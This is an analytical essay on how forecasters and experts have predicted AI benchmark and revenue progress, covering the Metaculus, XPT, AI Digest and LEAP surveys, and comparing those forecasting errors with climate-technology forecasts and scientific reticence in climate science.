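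Todd's own forecast is more informative here because it is a probability. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027, and it happened more than a year before that. He says he expected a wider gap between hard benchmark questions, which have known answers, and problems that need new ideas. That seems like a reasonable belief for 2025, and many mathematicians probably shared it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the result, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

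### Where the benchmarks stand now

AI systems have come close to the maximum score on the tests that surprised people most in the 2021 contest. On Metaculus, the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) settled at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. Hypermind's forecasters had expected 52% in mid-2025. On MMLU, the best models had passed 90% by the time *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a much harder test. MMLU's makers set the level for human experts at 89.8%.

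Several AI systems earned all 42 points at the July 2026 Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of one forecaster's predictions for the year. A gold medal, which the superforecasters had thought very unlikely by 2025, no longer separates the best systems from one another.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes classic reasoning benchmarks as text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within a few hours. Benchmarks of this type are now mostly saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that further progress barely shows. Epoch AI suggests giving up one of these features, for example by setting tasks that take much longer or are harder to grade.

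Saturation also makes these benchmarks less useful for measuring how much forecasters underpredict progress. With the MATH record at 94.8%, a forecast of no change could be too low by at most 5.2 points, compared with 93 points in 2021.

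## Did the same forecasters run low on everything?

The forecasters who underestimated progress on AI benchmarks overestimated progress in some other areas. The Metaculus crowd overestimated growth in computing power. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about clean technology.

These cases matter because most accounts of AI forecasting concentrate on forecasts that were too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, states that AI capabilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade", and cites Steinhardt's contest and the AI Impacts survey. Testing whether forecasters generally guess too low also requires questions on which outcomes could fall short of their forecasts.

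### Sixty-nine questions on Metaculus

The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament in 2019. The tournament's 111 questions had deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Some concerned benchmark records, and others concerned computing power, the number of new papers in branches of machine learning, or economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and Prieto compared those answers with the site's combined forecast when each question closed.

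Prieto calculated the outcome percentile for each question. On some questions a lower number meant faster progress, so he reversed those, and a high percentile always meant that AI had advanced faster than the crowd expected. He then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the percentiles were evenly spread. If *S*(*p*) is the share of results at or below percentile *p*, written as a fraction, the test looks for the largest gap between that share and *p* itself:

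*D* = max |*S*(*p*) − *p*|

With 69 independent results, *D* has to exceed about 0.16 to be significant at the 5% level, and it did not. But if 60% of results had come in above the crowd's medians, the gap at the median would have been only 0.10, and the test would often have missed it.

The differences between subjects were clearer. The crowd underestimated benchmarks and overestimated computing power and paper counts. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. The 95% confidence interval for the average benchmark percentile did not overlap the intervals for computing power or papers, and a regression gave p-values below 0.01 for the difference between benchmarks and each of the other subjects.

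Prieto doubted that some of the other measures were very relevant to AI. The computing questions included one on the total computing power of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Most of these machines run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest lack the graphics chips that developers usually use to train AI. Graphics chips also became much more expensive during the pandemic, when supply chains broke down and cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of them. This temporary price rise probably explains the biggest misses on computing power.

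Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Forecasters didn't always overestimate these counts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) reports that its crowd predicted 10,793 AI papers on one preprint server for July to September 2020, and the actual count was 10,808.

The overestimates show that the crowd did not forecast too low on every question. They are weaker evidence that it expected too much of AI itself, since a forecaster can be right about AI and wrong about the price of graphics chips.

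The crowd was also overconfident when it was too optimistic. Results below the median were more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, only one in five of those results would have been that low. Prieto did not think the biggest misses came from papers that appeared just before the deadline and changed the answer, as Minerva had in Steinhardt's contest.

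Top forecasters and AI safety experts showed no evidence of bias in either direction on an earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. Only 34 of the questions had resolved, too few to compare forecasts across topics.

At least one benchmark forecast was too high. The Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022) covered the harder part of QuALITY, the reading test on which the tournament's participants had forecast too low. The crowd forecast 80.6 for January 2025, but the question resolved at 69.7. The record rises only when someone runs the test and publishes a higher score, so the low result may partly reflect a lack of interest in an ageing benchmark.

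Most of the answers in Prieto's analysis came before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some economic forecasts have since turned out too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

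### Images altered to fool AI

Forecasts in Steinhardt's 2021 contest were too high on one benchmark, an adversarial version of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs that a system must sort into ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. In the adversarial version, an attacker tries to make the system misclassify a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would still recognise the object. The score is the share of pictures that the system still gets right.

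The forecasters expected a score of 70.4% by June 2022. The actual record was somewhat lower but still within the range they considered reasonably likely. A method presented at a 2023 conference reached 70.69%, so the forecast was early by roughly a year.

The miss on image classifiers was small, but it is a useful comparison because those forecasts came from the same platform as the MATH forecasts, with the same deadline and prize money. If low pay or poor software had pushed every forecast down, this one should have been too low as well. A better explanation is that the methods behind the big gains on MATH and MMLU, such as training language models on more text, did little to protect image classifiers from attack.

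### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament missed by much more. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports that on the settled questions both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

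One question was about the 2024 cost of green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The forecasts for direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air, were even further off. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. This total depends heavily on when a few plants open, however. A single plant capturing half a million tonnes a year would have lifted the total above the superforecasters' median.

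The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and clean technology, which made them more accurate on the four AI questions but less accurate on hydrogen and direct air capture. The AI and clean technology experts were probably different people, because the institute's comparison uses specialists answering questions in their own field. The superforecasters are therefore better evidence that the same people forecast too low in one field and too high in the other.

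Energy analysts also made forecasts that were too optimistic. The Energy Transitions Commission (2023) reported that hydrogen costs had fallen more slowly than forecast. It blamed higher commodity prices, slow policy and geopolitical conflict, which had kept prices in the rest of the world from falling towards Chinese levels. In *Getting real about capturing carbon from the air*, Herzog, Morris and colleagues criticise many modelling studies for being too optimistic about the cost of direct air capture and how fast it could grow. A tournament participant who relied on such projections could easily have forecast too high without being personally optimistic.

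### Forecasting no change

The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants beat neither across the settled questions, partly because many of these questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

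Expecting little change was therefore a sensible habit for most of this tournament. Someone who learned it from a long record of successful forecasts will naturally apply it to AI benchmarks, where it worked badly. This could explain why the superforecasters gave lower forecasts than the experts on AI, but not why their forecasts for carbon capture were so high.

### Little change or less alarm?

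The superforecasters expected hydrogen and carbon capture to change more than they did. Taken at face value, these clean-technology forecasts show that the same pull towards the status quo does not lower every forecast.

The forecasters could still have had a weaker bias towards the status quo. A forecaster who starts from overly optimistic projections can adjust them towards caution and still be too optimistic. Suppose the published projections put hydrogen at $3 a kilogram and a cautious superforecaster raised that to $4.50. Her forecast would have leaned towards the status quo but still been too low. Checking this would require knowing which projections the participants had read.

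Forecasters may also have leaned towards less alarming outcomes. Slow AI progress would reassure anyone who fears the technology, and cheap hydrogen and working carbon capture would reassure people worried about the climate. The forecasts about altered images also fit this pattern, since a system that is harder to fool is safer. This explanation is an inference from the direction of the errors. The Forecasting Research Institute does not propose it, and we can't tell from the results why participants chose their numbers.

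There are good reasons to doubt that forecasters lean towards reassuring outcomes. Faster growth in computing power would bring more capable AI sooner, so a crowd that preferred reassuring outcomes should have underestimated that growth, but the crowd overestimated it. The older energy forecasts that Meng and colleagues checked also erred towards the gloomier outlook. It is also easy to label an outcome "reassuring" after seeing which way a forecast missed. A fairer test would have people rate how alarming each possible outcome is before anyone knows the answers, then check whether their forecasts lean away from the alarming ones.

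Alternatively, forecasters may underestimate progress in software and overestimate progress in physical products. A research group can break a benchmark record with a new model, while hydrogen and carbon capture need factories, permits and buyers. This explanation also fits the computing results, but it doesn't fit solar panels, which became cheap faster than most people expected. The forecasts cover so few kinds of question that several explanations will fit them.

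### How many separate misses are there?

There are fewer separate misses than there are questions, because one event can affect many forecasts.

Suppose four results each fall in the top tenth of their forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated and the results are independent, the probability of this is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so it would be strong evidence of bias. But if a single advance drives all four scores, so that they land in the top tenth together or not at all, the probability is 1 in 10.

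Most real cases are somewhere in between. Let each of *n* forecast errors have variance σ², and let every pair have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

(σ² ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The average of *m* independent errors has variance σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent errors that would carry as much information about the average:

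*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For four errors with a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 4 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.2. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which here is 1.25.

The formula applies to the average error and doesn't directly give the probability of four extreme results. If the errors follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.8, that probability is about 1 in 30. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since estimating the real correlation would take many rounds of forecasts. With a correlation of 0.3, four errors would count as about two independent errors.

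In the 2022 tournament, three of the four AI results fell in the top tenth of the superforecasters' predictions, but only the Olympiad result fell in the top tenth of the experts'. Better language models helped with all four, so the results are probably highly correlated, which would make them much weaker evidence of bias than four independent results. If one very high result multiplies the odds of bias by four, four independent ones multiply them by 256, but four that all come from a single advance still multiply them by only four.

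Prieto's tests also treated the questions as independent. If the 69 errors had an average correlation of 0.1, they would estimate the overall average only about as precisely as nine independent errors would. The p-values for the differences between subjects are probably too small for the same reason, since one jump in chip prices could throw off several computing forecasts.

The evidence against a general tendency to forecast too low has the same weakness. Hydrogen and direct air capture both depend on energy prices and government support, so the two forecasting misses may not be fully independent.

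Surveying more forecasters gives a better picture of what a field believes, but little evidence of how often its beliefs are wrong. Over a thousand researchers took part in the survey whose forecast for an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem was about 2054. The solution came early, but it is a single outcome, however many researchers made the forecast.

Arctic sea ice has the same limitation, because Stroeve and colleagues had only one real Arctic to compare with their model runs. The trends for 1979 to 2006 and 1979 to 2011 share 28 of the longer period's 33 years, so the second largely repeats the first. Successive Septembers with low ice aren't separate misses either, because thin ice can carry over from one year to the next and internal variability can last for decades. Antarctic sea ice is closer to a second trial, and the models erred in the opposite direction there.

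## Did forecasters correct the error after seeing it?

Forecasters corrected part of the error. A crowd predicting 2025 benchmark scores was right or nearly right on several, but the forecasts of a large panel of experts were again too low in 2025 and 2026.

Whether forecasters repeat an error after seeing it is a clue to its cause. If the forecasters of 2021 didn't know how quickly language models were improving, their forecasts should have become more accurate once they saw the 2022 results. If they lean towards low numbers whatever the evidence, their later forecasts should still have been too low. The test isn't conclusive, because a forecaster who knows she leans low can raise her numbers to compensate, and one who has caught up can underestimate progress again when it speeds up.

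### The 2023 round

Jacob Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022, less than three weeks after Minerva set its record of 50.3% on MATH. By June 2023 the MATH record had risen to 69.6%, a little below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were slightly higher than his and slightly more accurate.

Steinhardt had also predicted most of the improvements behind the new MATH record, though he forgot that developers would train bigger models on more text. The contest rules helped his forecast a little. The researchers who set the record scored roughly ten points higher with another method, but it used training data that the rules excluded. That score would probably have been above his median.

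Hypermind's crowd had an extra month but did worse. Its range for MATH was narrow and contained the result, but its forecast for MMLU was too low. In July 2022 its median for MMLU was 72.5%, and Steinhardt said publicly that this looked too low because combining two existing systems should already give 74.2%. GPT-4 then set a record far above the crowd's range.

Hypermind, the only crowd in both rounds, corrected one of two forecasts. Metaculus did not take part in the 2021 round, so its accuracy in 2023 is not evidence that anyone learned from the first miss.

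### The AI Digest survey

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 about how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior and expecting fast progress. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and X posts. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

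Three of the benchmarks were new to forecasters. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote for it, and Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity contests. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a solution by human experts gets 1. The last column is the actual gain divided by the gain that the median forecast implied, so a number above 1 means the forecast was too low.

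| Benchmark | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |

Some participants overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because they reasoned from earlier benchmarks that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. They forecast a number close to the maximum. On Cybench, many expected companies to withhold high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. They misjudged what companies would disclose more than how fast AI would progress.

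The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right partly because two opposite errors offset each other. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was well below the final result before the announcement and somewhat above it afterwards. Going by the counts in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about a third of the people on the leaderboard had answered before the announcement. Those participants also saw a SWE-bench record of 55%, and using that as the starting point would make the ratio 0.78 instead of 0.56.

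Participants did much worse at forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. But even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion, at the top of the growth rates that many participants mentioned, would have given only $19.2 billion. Participants also overestimated the share of Americans who would call technology the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

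The benchmark results are hard to reconcile with a universal tendency to underestimate, but they don't show that the forecasters of 2021 had improved. The participants were mostly different people, who followed AI closely enough to subscribe to a newsletter about it. Expecting human-level AI soon did not in itself help, since participants who expected it by 2030 scored about the same as the rest.

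Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before o3. Her revenue forecast was far too low, like everyone else's.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts answer new questions every month, as do superforecasters and members of the public.

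In the first survey, the median expert expected the FrontierMath record to rise from 19% to 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. At the end of 2025 the record was 40.7%, so it had risen 1.8 times as much as the median expert expected. The typical expert had given about a one-in-four chance to anything above 41.3%, so this result was not very surprising. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts, and the public expected 27%.

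Some panelists knew of the earlier error, but the panel disagreed about whether it was relevant to harder mathematics. One panelist argued for a high forecast because MATH scores had jumped from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023. Others thought the fastest progress was over, and a mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math".

The panel expected faster progress on famous unsolved problems than the AI researchers who had forecast a solution in about 2054. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This was a lower bar, since help counted. Opinions varied widely, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance above 81% and another quarter putting it below 30%.

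Results overtook later surveys almost immediately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming tasks, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

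By the spring of 2026, panelists rated AI's social impact higher than they had nine months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their ratings on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

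Their short-range forecasts were still low. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of work for a human expert, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

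### Checking the size of the FrontierMath miss

Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his forecasts in October 2026. He writes that he expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

Todd's miss was probably much smaller, because the date looks wrong. The panel's FrontierMath question covered 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, not the end of 2026. Todd also says he was more bullish than most. If the median expert expected 31% at the end of 2025 and 55% at the end of 2027, a forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 would have been more pessimistic than most. The 32% was more likely for the end of 2025, when the record was 40.7%, which would make his forecast about nine points too low.

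The test has also changed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a new version in June 2026 fixed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 300 or so problems in the three tiers that the panel forecast, Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed five. If all those faults had made the official answers wrong, a perfect system would have scored only about 57% on the old version, though many of the faults were probably less serious. If the 94% is a score on the new version, it isn't strictly comparable with forecasts from 2025. LEAP's rules allow for this by calling for tests on the original problems where possible.

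Even on the harshest assumption, the experts underestimated the pace of progress. Taking 94% of that 57% gives about 54%, which is roughly what the median expert expected for the end of 2027, 15 months later.

For the end of 2025, the AI Digest survey and LEAP both used Epoch AI's own runs of the first three tiers, but they started from different numbers. AI Digest supplied OpenAI's figure of about 24% for o3, while Epoch AI's best measurement of the same model was 18.7%. The AI Digest crowd expected a gain of 16 points. Added to 18.7%, that gain would give 34.7%, which is closer to the LEAP panel's 31% than to the actual result. So the crowd's forecast was accurate partly because its starting figure was too high.

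### A trend that sped up

Three of Todd's forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and he underestimated progress in the other two. He thinks the main problem was that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and nobody could tell in early 2025 whether this would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and his forecasts then improved. One of them, a METR time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, seemed on track in October, but the other panelists' answers were already out of date.

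On this explanation, the error comes more from a lack of knowledge than from a fixed bias. Forecasting halfway between the trends is reasonable when forecasters don't know which one will hold, but their forecasts will keep being too low if they continue to do this while progress accelerates.

Cotra overestimated progress on most benchmarks in 2025. She then forecast that the longest software task on which models succeed half the time would grow from under five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, she writes in *Hurtling through 2026*, this already seemed clearly too conservative. A constant tendency to forecast too low would not explain her earlier overestimates.

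### Forecasts that ran fast

Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. The best documented are those in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the measurable developments in the scenario had happened at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75%. At that pace, progress that the scenario expected in a year would take 16 months.

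The total depends on how the predictions are combined. In the February grading, averaging over categories gave roughly 58 to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress was most clearly slow on SWE-bench Verified, where *AI 2027* had the score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, while the scenario had the largest company earning $38 billion then.

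*AI 2027* is also a scenario, not a median forecast. Todd notes that it described the course its creators thought most likely, which came earlier than their medians. Lifland's median for the full automation of coding is in the early 2030s. Progress slower than the scenario therefore doesn't show that its creators' median forecasts were too early.

Company leaders made bolder, less detailed predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as expecting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. It also reports that Elon Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. There is no agreed test for either claim. Todd's rough rule is that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. If so, they were too optimistic,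 but their error was smaller than that of most forecasters, who were too pessimistic.

The panel was far more cautious than these leaders, but one of its best-known numbers is easy to misread. Murphy and colleagues report a 23% chance of "rapid progress" by 2030, meaning that AI would match or surpass the best people in most fields. But the panelists were estimating what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. They would have given the same answer if they all thought there was a 23% chance that everyone would choose it, or if they were all sure that 23% of members would.

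### Should readers shift forecasts upwards?

One way to correct for the misses of 2022 would be to multiply every forecast gain by a fixed factor, which can be tried on the AI Digest results. In the 2021 contest, the actual gain on MMLU was about 1.8 times the forecast gain. The ratio on MATH was much larger, but applying it would push most forecasts well past 100%. The table applies the MMLU ratio, and a milder one of 1.5, to four of the 2025 forecasts.

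| Benchmark | Median forecast | Forecast gain × 1.5 | Forecast gain × 1.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 48% | 53% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 101% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 78% | 88% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 76% | 84% | 82% |

The larger correction would have made the Cybench forecast very accurate but the other three worse, raising the average error from about 10 points to about 12. It would also have put the SWE-bench Verified forecast above 100%. Stretching the log-odds instead would have lowered that forecast to about 95%, which is still much too high. The milder correction would have reduced the average error to about 8.5 points. But nobody could have known in January 2025 that 1.5 was a better choice than 1.8, or that the SWE-bench forecast needed a downward correction.

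Forecasters could also leave the median alone and give more probability to very high results. Suppose a forecaster's median for Cybench was 62% and she gave a one-in-ten chance to more than 75%. If her distribution was bell-shaped, the result of 82% was at about her 98th percentile. If she widened only the upper half, so that she gave the same one-in-ten chance to more than 85%, the result would be at about her 87th percentile, which is still high but less surprising.

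Under the logarithmic scoring rule, this change would raise her score on Cybench by 0.75. It would lower her score by about 0.57 on a forecast like FrontierMath's, where the result was close to the median, because she has spread the same probability over a wider range. Her score on SWE-bench Verified, where the result was in the lower half, would not change. If her distributions were equally wide on all four benchmarks, the gains and losses would nearly cancel. Widening can't lower her score on any one question by more than 0.57, whereas the loss from shifting the median grows the further the result falls below the shifted median.

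The AI Digest forecasters' ranges seem to have needed little widening for benchmarks but much more for revenue. Some forecasters gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI found that between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, depending on the benchmark, with an average of 81%. For revenue, only 58% did. More than a hundred people gave ranges for each question, but these percentages are based on only a handful of outcomes.

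The case for shifting forecasts upwards is stronger for LEAP. Its medians were too low for FrontierMath in 2025 and for LiveCodeBench Pro, and METR's time horizon had nearly reached the year-end forecast within weeks. But Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute chose to highlight these results, and a single acceleration in AI progress could explain all three. A reader of the panel's next forecast would do better to check which trend the panelists assumed than to add a fixed percentage. If the median implies slower progress than the past year's, and the panelists give no reason for a slowdown, it is probably too low.

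## Could fear of sounding alarmist explain both errors?

Scientists might give low estimates because overestimating would hurt them more than underestimating. Several climate scientists describe feeling this pressure, but there is little evidence of how much it has changed their estimates. It doesn't explain the AI forecasts well, because the forecasters with the largest errors had little reason to fear giving a high number.

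### Hansen and scientific reticence

*Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007) describes a lawsuit by carmakers against California's air regulator. Hansen, a NASA scientist, had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't name one on the spot, although the relevant scientists had seemed deeply worried when he talked or wrote to them.

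Hansen called scientists' silence "scientific reticence" and suspected that it had to do with their careers. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. Hansen noticed that people regarded the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that cautious scientists also won more research money. After his 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticized specific parts of the paper. He also thought that journals more readily accepted papers that were full of caveats and did not push their conclusions too far.

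Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove any of this. Nor did he want the IPCC to change, since he thought its caution gave its conclusions their authority. He wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to write a separate report on sea level in plain language. The argument has continued since, for instance in Spratt (2025), in *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?*

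### The price of a false alarm

In a later book, which Brysse and colleagues cite, Hansen wrote that scientists fear "crying wolf" more immediately than they fear "fiddling while Rome burns". A false alarm embarrasses the scientist who raised it, often within months, but few people will blame a particular scientist for saying nothing about a disaster that comes decades later.

Suppose she thinks a disaster has probability *p*. A false alarm would cost her *A*, and staying silent before a real disaster would cost her *S*. Warning is the cheaper choice for her if (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pS*, which means that

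*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *S*).

If a false alarm would harm an expert four times as much as a missed disaster, it is in her interest to warn only when she is more than 80% sure. But for the public, a missed disaster may be worse than a false alarm. If it is four times as bad, people would want to hear about any disaster with more than a 20% chance of happening.

Unequal costs also affect numerical estimates. Say that each centimetre by which she overestimates sea-level rise costs her *a*, and each centimetre by which she underestimates it costs *b*. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability she gives to a rise of *x* or less. Raising her published figure slightly above *x* adds an expected cost of *a* × *F*(*x*) and saves *b* × (1 − *F*(*x*)) per centimetre. Her cost is lowest where these are equal:

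*F*(*x*) = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If overestimating is three times as bad for a forecaster as underestimating by the same amount, she should publish her 25th percentile instead of her median. Three-quarters of outcomes would then exceed her published figures, even if her private beliefs were calibrated.

She lowers the figure more when she is more uncertain. In a bell-shaped distribution, the 25th percentile is about two-thirds of a standard deviation below the median. If her median is 60 centimetres, she publishes about 57 when her standard deviation is 5 and about 40 when it is 30.

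Fear of false alarms should therefore distort assessments most where scientists know the least. That fits the IPCC's record of projecting global temperature well and ice sheets badly. It fits Antarctic sea ice less well, because scientists understood that poorly too, but the models projected too much loss.

Brysse and colleagues think scientists have absorbed the unequal penalties as values, which they follow even when nobody is threatening them. They point to a statistician who claimed that missing a real effect (a Type 2 error) is a missed opportunity rather than a true error. Reputation matters a great deal in science, and a dramatic claim can damage it among colleagues as well as opponents. Brysse and colleagues suggest that the damage may be greater for women, because people are quicker to dismiss them as emotional, but leave the question to future research.

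### Criticism from one side

Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, describe how estimates can come out low even when scientists aren't timid and report what they believe. If critics attack every alarming result and leave the reassuring ones alone, scientists will find and correct the mistakes in the alarming results, while similar mistakes in the reassuring ones survive. The accepted view then gradually becomes more reassuring. Scientists who try hard to be fair to the critics may add to this effect.

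The idea comes from P. W. Hirt's research on logging in US public forests. The timber industry hired experts to attack studies that suggested cutting fewer trees, but optimistic studies faced no such scrutiny. The accepted "sustainable" level of logging ended up more than twice as high as later work supported.

Scientists who fear sounding alarmist privately expect worse than they publish, but if one-sided criticism has distorted the evidence itself, scientists' private estimates will be too low as well.

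To test their idea, Freudenburg and Muselli looked at how four large American newspapers reported new climate findings. An earlier study had shown that these papers exaggerated disagreement among climate scientists, so they seemed unlikely to favour alarming results. The sample covered the two coldest and two hottest months of 1998 to 2002 and of 2008. Of 137 articles, 117 reported that climate change or its effects were worse than scientists had thought, 15 that they were about as expected, and 5 that they were less bad.

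The count is lopsided, but newspaper coverage may not represent the science well. An editor can quote too many sceptics in political stories and still prefer science stories with frightening results. Freudenburg and Muselli themselves note that "worse than previously thought" attracts more attention than "roughly correct". Galiani and colleagues later found that newspapers leaned towards the severe end of the IPCC's findings, which makes this selection problem look serious. The articles in the count also compared new findings with older expectations, and most concerned the implications of climate change rather than changes already observed.

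Even a perfect sample would show only that expectations had been too low, not that one-sided criticism was responsible. An accepted view that lagged behind the evidence would produce the same count. A better test would compare topics that critics attack heavily with topics they ignore. Freudenburg and Muselli call their study an initial test and ask readers to interpret it cautiously.

### Seepage

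Critics may also influence scientists who know that the critics are wrong. Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Seepage*, argued in 2015 that scientists can be susceptible to contrarian arguments even while rebutting them. (Naomi Oreskes is also one of the four people behind the least-drama paper, so the two are not fully independent.)

*Seepage*, a summary by Lewandowsky on Shaping Tomorrow's World, describes three psychological mechanisms. In stereotype threat, people who know that others see them as alarmists play down a danger to avoid confirming the stereotype. In pluralistic ignorance, a loud minority leads most people to believe, wrongly, that few others share their view, so they keep quiet. In the third-person effect, people tend to think that propaganda works on others but not on themselves.

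Psychologists had documented all three outside climate science. To show that they also affect climate scientists, Lewandowsky and colleagues examined research on the supposed "pause" in global warming in the early 2000s, which they regard as an ordinary fluctuation. Scientists nevertheless wrote many papers to explain it, and leading journals devoted special issues to it, while the unusually fast warming between 1992 and 2007 had attracted no comparable effort. Lewandowsky and colleagues think scientists had picked up the question, and the word "pause", from contrarians.

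The climate scientist Richard Betts disagreed. According to Lewandowsky's *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*, Betts said that scientists had long studied short-term variability, and that the fast warming after 1992 needed no special explanation because the cooling effect of a volcanic eruption was wearing off. Lewandowsky replied that an eruption could not account for all of the 15-year periods in the study, and that some recent papers had treated a short slowdown as a puzzle for climate science, although scientists had once known better.

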